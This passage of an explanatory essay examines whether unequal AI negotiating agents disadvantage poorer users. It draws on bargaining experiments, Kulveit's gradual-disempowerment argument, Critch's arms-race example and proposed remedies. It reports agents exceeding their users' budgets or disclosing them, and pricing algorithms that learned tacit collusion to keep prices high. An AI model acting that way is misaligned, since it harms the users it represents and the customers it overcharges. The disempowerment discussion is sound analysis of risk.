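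### Weak sellers and weak buyers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine older models negotiate over real cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller had an estimate of the wholesale cost. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. When a weaker model replaced it on one side, that model paid 1 to 2 per cent more as the buyer or received 7 to 14 per cent less as the seller.

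Those are losses of revenue, so the loss of profit can be much larger. A dealer who paid $16,000 for a car and sells it for $17,200 instead of $20,000 loses 14 per cent of the price but 70 per cent of the profit. The percentages are also based on average payments of about $1.4 million, so the most expensive properties largely determine them.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the supply-chain study, reports a similar imbalance between two OpenAI models. When the buyer used GPT-5.2, a seller using the same model kept about 62 per cent of the gains from trade, while a seller using the smaller GPT-5-mini kept 48 per cent. When the seller used GPT-5.2, a buyer got 38 per cent using GPT-5.2 and 35 per cent using GPT-5-mini. Shoppers may therefore lose less by using a weak assistant than people who sell for a living, such as a freelance designer negotiating her fee.

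Project Deal does not fit this pattern, since using Haiku lost buyers nearly as much money as it lost sellers. One possible reason is that second-hand goods have no list price. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the goods had one, and even a weak buyer agent could refuse to go above it, though some agents with generous budgets told the seller how much they had and then paid more than the list price.

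Stronger models got better terms in all three studies when both models came from the same company. Capability predicts the terms less well when the models come from different companies. In the supply-chain study, Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to OpenAI's and Google's flagships. The researchers also told both agents how much each side lost by waiting, and these figures affected the split far more than the choice of model. A user could therefore gain by telling her agent to act as though she could wait, without paying for a better model.

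Better information doesn't always help either. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that across five models, the agent with more information than its opponent got the smaller share of the gains. When only the seller was fully informed, its share was 17 to 41 percentage points below the buyer's. Game theory predicts the opposite, so these agents evidently did not exploit their extra information.

### Does the gap close as cheap models improve?

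None of these studies followed cheap and expensive assistants over several years, so they offer only indirect evidence that cheap models are becoming less likely to make serious mistakes. When models in the supply-chain study negotiated with copies of themselves, at least one side accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2 per cent of cases with the weakest models, 0.6 per cent with mid-range models and none with flagships. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget about 12 per cent of the time. Such mistakes were worst when the budget was low, so better cheap models would help people with little money most.

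A party whose assistant avoids serious mistakes can still get a worse deal. GPT-5-mini was one of the mid-range models that almost never accepted a loss, but it still got worse terms than GPT-5.2. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) finds large differences among newer models too. When selling and making the first offer, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1 took four or five rounds and got at least 75 per cent of the gains, while Doubao 2.0 Pro settled in about two rounds for 55 per cent.

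In a few years, a cheap assistant may be as good as today's best and still lose to the best one available then. How much this matters depends on the task. Sharp and colleagues expect a "good-enough" tier to handle most ordinary work if extra capability brings smaller and smaller gains. A cheap agent that fills in a benefits form correctly does as well as an expensive one. But in a negotiation or a lawsuit, the result also depends on how good the other side's agent is. The same is true of group decisions, as in Google DeepMind's simulated budget discussions.

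### Kulveit's argument

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) argues that even if everyone had an assistant perfectly aligned with them, people could still lose influence, because companies and states also pursue goals. For illustration, he gives people 60 per cent of the world's power to act, and companies and states 20 per cent each. If only people got AI agents, their share would rise, but it would be strange to expect AI companies and the US government to have no agents.

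Once everybody has an assistant, how strong each one is will depend on how much its user spends. Every citizen might get a basic assistant, but a company could buy more computation and have a much stronger one.

Big companies can already hire better lawyers than the people who sue them, but Kulveit thinks AI makes this inequality worse. At present both sides rely on human brains, so a company's legal argument may be no better than its cleverest lawyer can make it, and a claimant can sometimes outwit that lawyer. A company that can buy more computation would not have this limit.

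Kulveit also thinks AI suits companies better than individuals. A brain is good at pursuing one person's goals, but a company has to divide its mental work among many employees, which loses information and slows decisions. AI could remove those obstacles. Even if each of a company's agents were no stronger than a citizen's, they could share information freely and work towards one goal. Citizens' agents have different goals, so they would have to agree among themselves before acting together.

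Kulveit would bet on the company, but he admits that nobody has a good theory of how differences in cognitive power affect bargaining. His research group had to cut its experiments on this to almost nothing for lack of funding. Experiments by others support the claim that better models tend to get better terms, but give less support to the claim that more computation always helps. In the supply-chain study, letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer made agreement faster but did not change how the two sides divided the gains.

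Agents in these experiments could also refuse a deal, which limits what a stronger opponent can take. If Asha would pay up to £25 for a lamp and the seller would accept £15, a seller with a better agent can take at most £10 from her, as long as her agent refuses to go above £25. She can't walk away from a lawsuit or a planning decision in the same way. Kulveit's argument is therefore most worrying for courts and politics, where researchers have done the least testing of unequal agents.

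### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit's argument is part of a larger concern, set out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), that humanity could permanently lose control of its economy, culture and governments without any AI system seizing power. People influence all three by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because none of them can function without people. A government that needs people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army has a practical reason to keep them reasonably satisfied.

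If AI replaced most workers, a government could raise its money by taxing AI companies and would depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue. When people lose influence in one area, this can also lead them to lose it in another. For example, a company that replaces its staff with AI no longer has to worry about strikes, and it can spend the wages it saves on lobbying against laws that protect workers elsewhere.

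Personal assistants could help people vote and bargain, but they could not make employers need those people's labour. If people lose influence mainly because others no longer depend on them, the better representation that assistants provide would address only part of the problem.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, observes that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, people may remain necessary to most employers and governments. Unequal agents would still be a problem, because that inequality can arise without AI replacing most workers.

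Kulveit still expects personal assistants to help at the margin, and he prefers a world with them to one in which only companies and states have good representation. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself recommends developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests.

### When both sides get better agents

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had earlier argued that giving everyone an AI system aligned with them would not automatically make society healthier, and could speed up a destructive outcome. His argument does not depend on some agents being stronger than others, since an arms race between two equal sides could also end destructively.

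Suppose a council has to route through traffic down one of two streets, and avoiding it is worth £8,000 to each street. The residents of each street can fight the decision with a basic agent for £1,000 or, for £3,000, an advanced one that commissions traffic models and files detailed objections. If the agents are equally good, each street has an even chance of winning. If only one street has an advanced agent, that street wins nine times in ten. The table shows what each street can expect to gain after paying for its agent.

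| | Other street uses basic agent | Other street uses advanced agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Asha's street uses basic agent** | £3,000 each | Asha's street −£200, other street £4,200 |
| **Asha's street uses advanced agent** | Asha's street £4,200, other street −£200 | £1,000 each |

Asha's street does better with the advanced agent whatever the other street does, so a loyal assistant would recommend it. The other street's assistant would give the same advice. Both streets therefore upgrade, and each can expect £1,000 instead of £3,000. Their chances of winning are the same as before, and the council has many more objections to read.

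Stronger agents on both sides can leave buyers and sellers better off when the agents create something of value, even though they waste money in a contest over a fixed prize. In the supply-chain study, pairs of the weakest models achieved 91 per cent of the possible gains from trade, while pairs of flagship models achieved nearly 99 per cent.

The two streets' agents could also agree to toss a coin and spend nothing on the dispute, in which case each street could expect £4,000. But each agent would need to know that the other was not secretly preparing objections. Critch's remedy would help with this. He wants AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users, which means that other people must be able to see what the systems are doing and whether they are fair. In his view, systems without these features create instability because people fight over what the systems are doing.

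Critch prefers to build openness in from the start. An optimist might expect a sufficiently loyal agent to adopt it voluntarily, because it would recognise that openness benefits its user. But in the example of the streets, each side would like the other to be open while keeping its own plans secret.

### Public agents and matched opponents

Governments could reduce the gap by paying for assistants, as Krier suggests, or by giving people computing credits. Either would guarantee everyone a minimum but would not limit what a rich opponent can spend. If a tenant gets £10 of computing for a dispute and her landlord buys £1,000 worth, he still has a hundred times as much.

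Public assistants would do the most good where the user has no opponent. Sharp and colleagues suggest agents that fill in forms and look for benefits their users are entitled to. People on low incomes face the most paperwork of this kind, and the success of their claims depends on the rules rather than on beating a stronger agent.

A reader replying to *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* proposes a more ambitious plan, in which the government assigns every citizen an equally powerful agent that the citizen can adjust to their own values. The agents would debate under fixed rules, like a parliament as large as the population. The reader thinks this would be safe only if the government banned the unregulated agents that rich or reckless people would otherwise use. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, and it would give the government that runs the agents even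 more control than the platforms have now.

Even if everyone had equally capable agents, wealth would still be unequal. Another reader points out that the rich could pull further ahead by using their agents for strategies that require a lot of capital.

Pattison and colleagues suggest giving agents credentials that show how capable they are, so that each can deal with others of similar strength. This would work best in a market with many possible partners. In Project Deal, for instance, the organisers could have let Haiku agents trade only with each other. But splitting a market leaves each seller with fewer potential buyers, so someone with an unusual item might do better dealing with a stronger agent than finding no buyer. A tenant in a dispute can't switch to a landlord with a weaker agent, and a citizen has only one tax office. In those cases, the stronger side would have to agree to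 use a weaker agent, or the law would have to require it.

### Coalitions and the comparison with lawyers

Users could also act together. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to help people discover that they share a grievance, and to help them complain or leave a service together. Suppose a phone company overcharges 10,000 customers by £15 each. None of them would pay £2,000 to pursue £15, but if their assistants find each other, they can split the cost and pay 20 pence each. For another £2 each, they could spend £20,000 on a stronger agent.

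This answers part of Kulveit's point about coordination. A reader replied to him that agents whose users share values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. The phone company's customers all want their money back, so their agents have little to argue about. But residents who disagree about closing a street would have no common position for a coalition to defend. Coalitions therefore protect people better against overcharging than against a company that can set some residents against others.

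Companies could form coalitions too. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without explicit agreement. Competition authorities might also object if customers' agents coordinated too closely, so a law encouraging customer coalitions would have to distinguish them from cartels.

Pattison and colleagues also ask whether unequal agents would be any worse than the inequality people already live with. Mainly wealthy people can afford lawyers, brokers and personal assistants, and AI agents could give everyone else some of the same help. A tenant whose landlord wrongly keeps a £300 deposit will rarely hire a lawyer, because it would cost more than she could recover. A cheap AI assistant could find the relevant rule and write the claim. The landlord's assistant may be far better, but it cannot do much if the rule is clear and she has receipts to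 support her claim.

This reply is persuasive for small disputes that people now abandon. It is weaker for a long case with thousands of documents, where a company could use extra computation to search for every possible argument. The tenant would be better off than she is now in a small dispute and perhaps worse off in a long case. Counting how many people have an assistant would not show which effect was larger.

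### Institutions that serve citizens

Kulveit concludes that technology is not enough. He thinks people also need institutions designed to preserve their ability to act, and something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens.

In the dispute between the two streets, such an institution could prevent the arms race without making the agents equal. Suppose the council commissions its own traffic survey and accepts no more than ten pages from each side. An advanced agent might then beat a basic one only 55 per cent of the time. If the other street uses a basic agent, Asha's street can expect £3,000 by keeping its own basic agent and £1,400 by upgrading. If the other street has already upgraded, her street can expect £2,600 by keeping its basic agent and £1,000 by upgrading. Neither street therefore has any reason to buy the advanced agent.

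Courts already limit the length of written arguments, and election laws in many countries limit spending for similar reasons. Rules like these are easiest to write for a formal contest with a judge or official in charge. They would do less about private bargaining, or about a company that quietly uses better agents to plan years ahead.

The remedy also relies on the state, which Kulveit says may come to need citizens less. A government that no longer depends on people's work or taxes has less reason to limit its own agents or those of the companies that fund it. If he is right about gradual disempowerment, such limits will be easier to win while governments and employers still need citizens.
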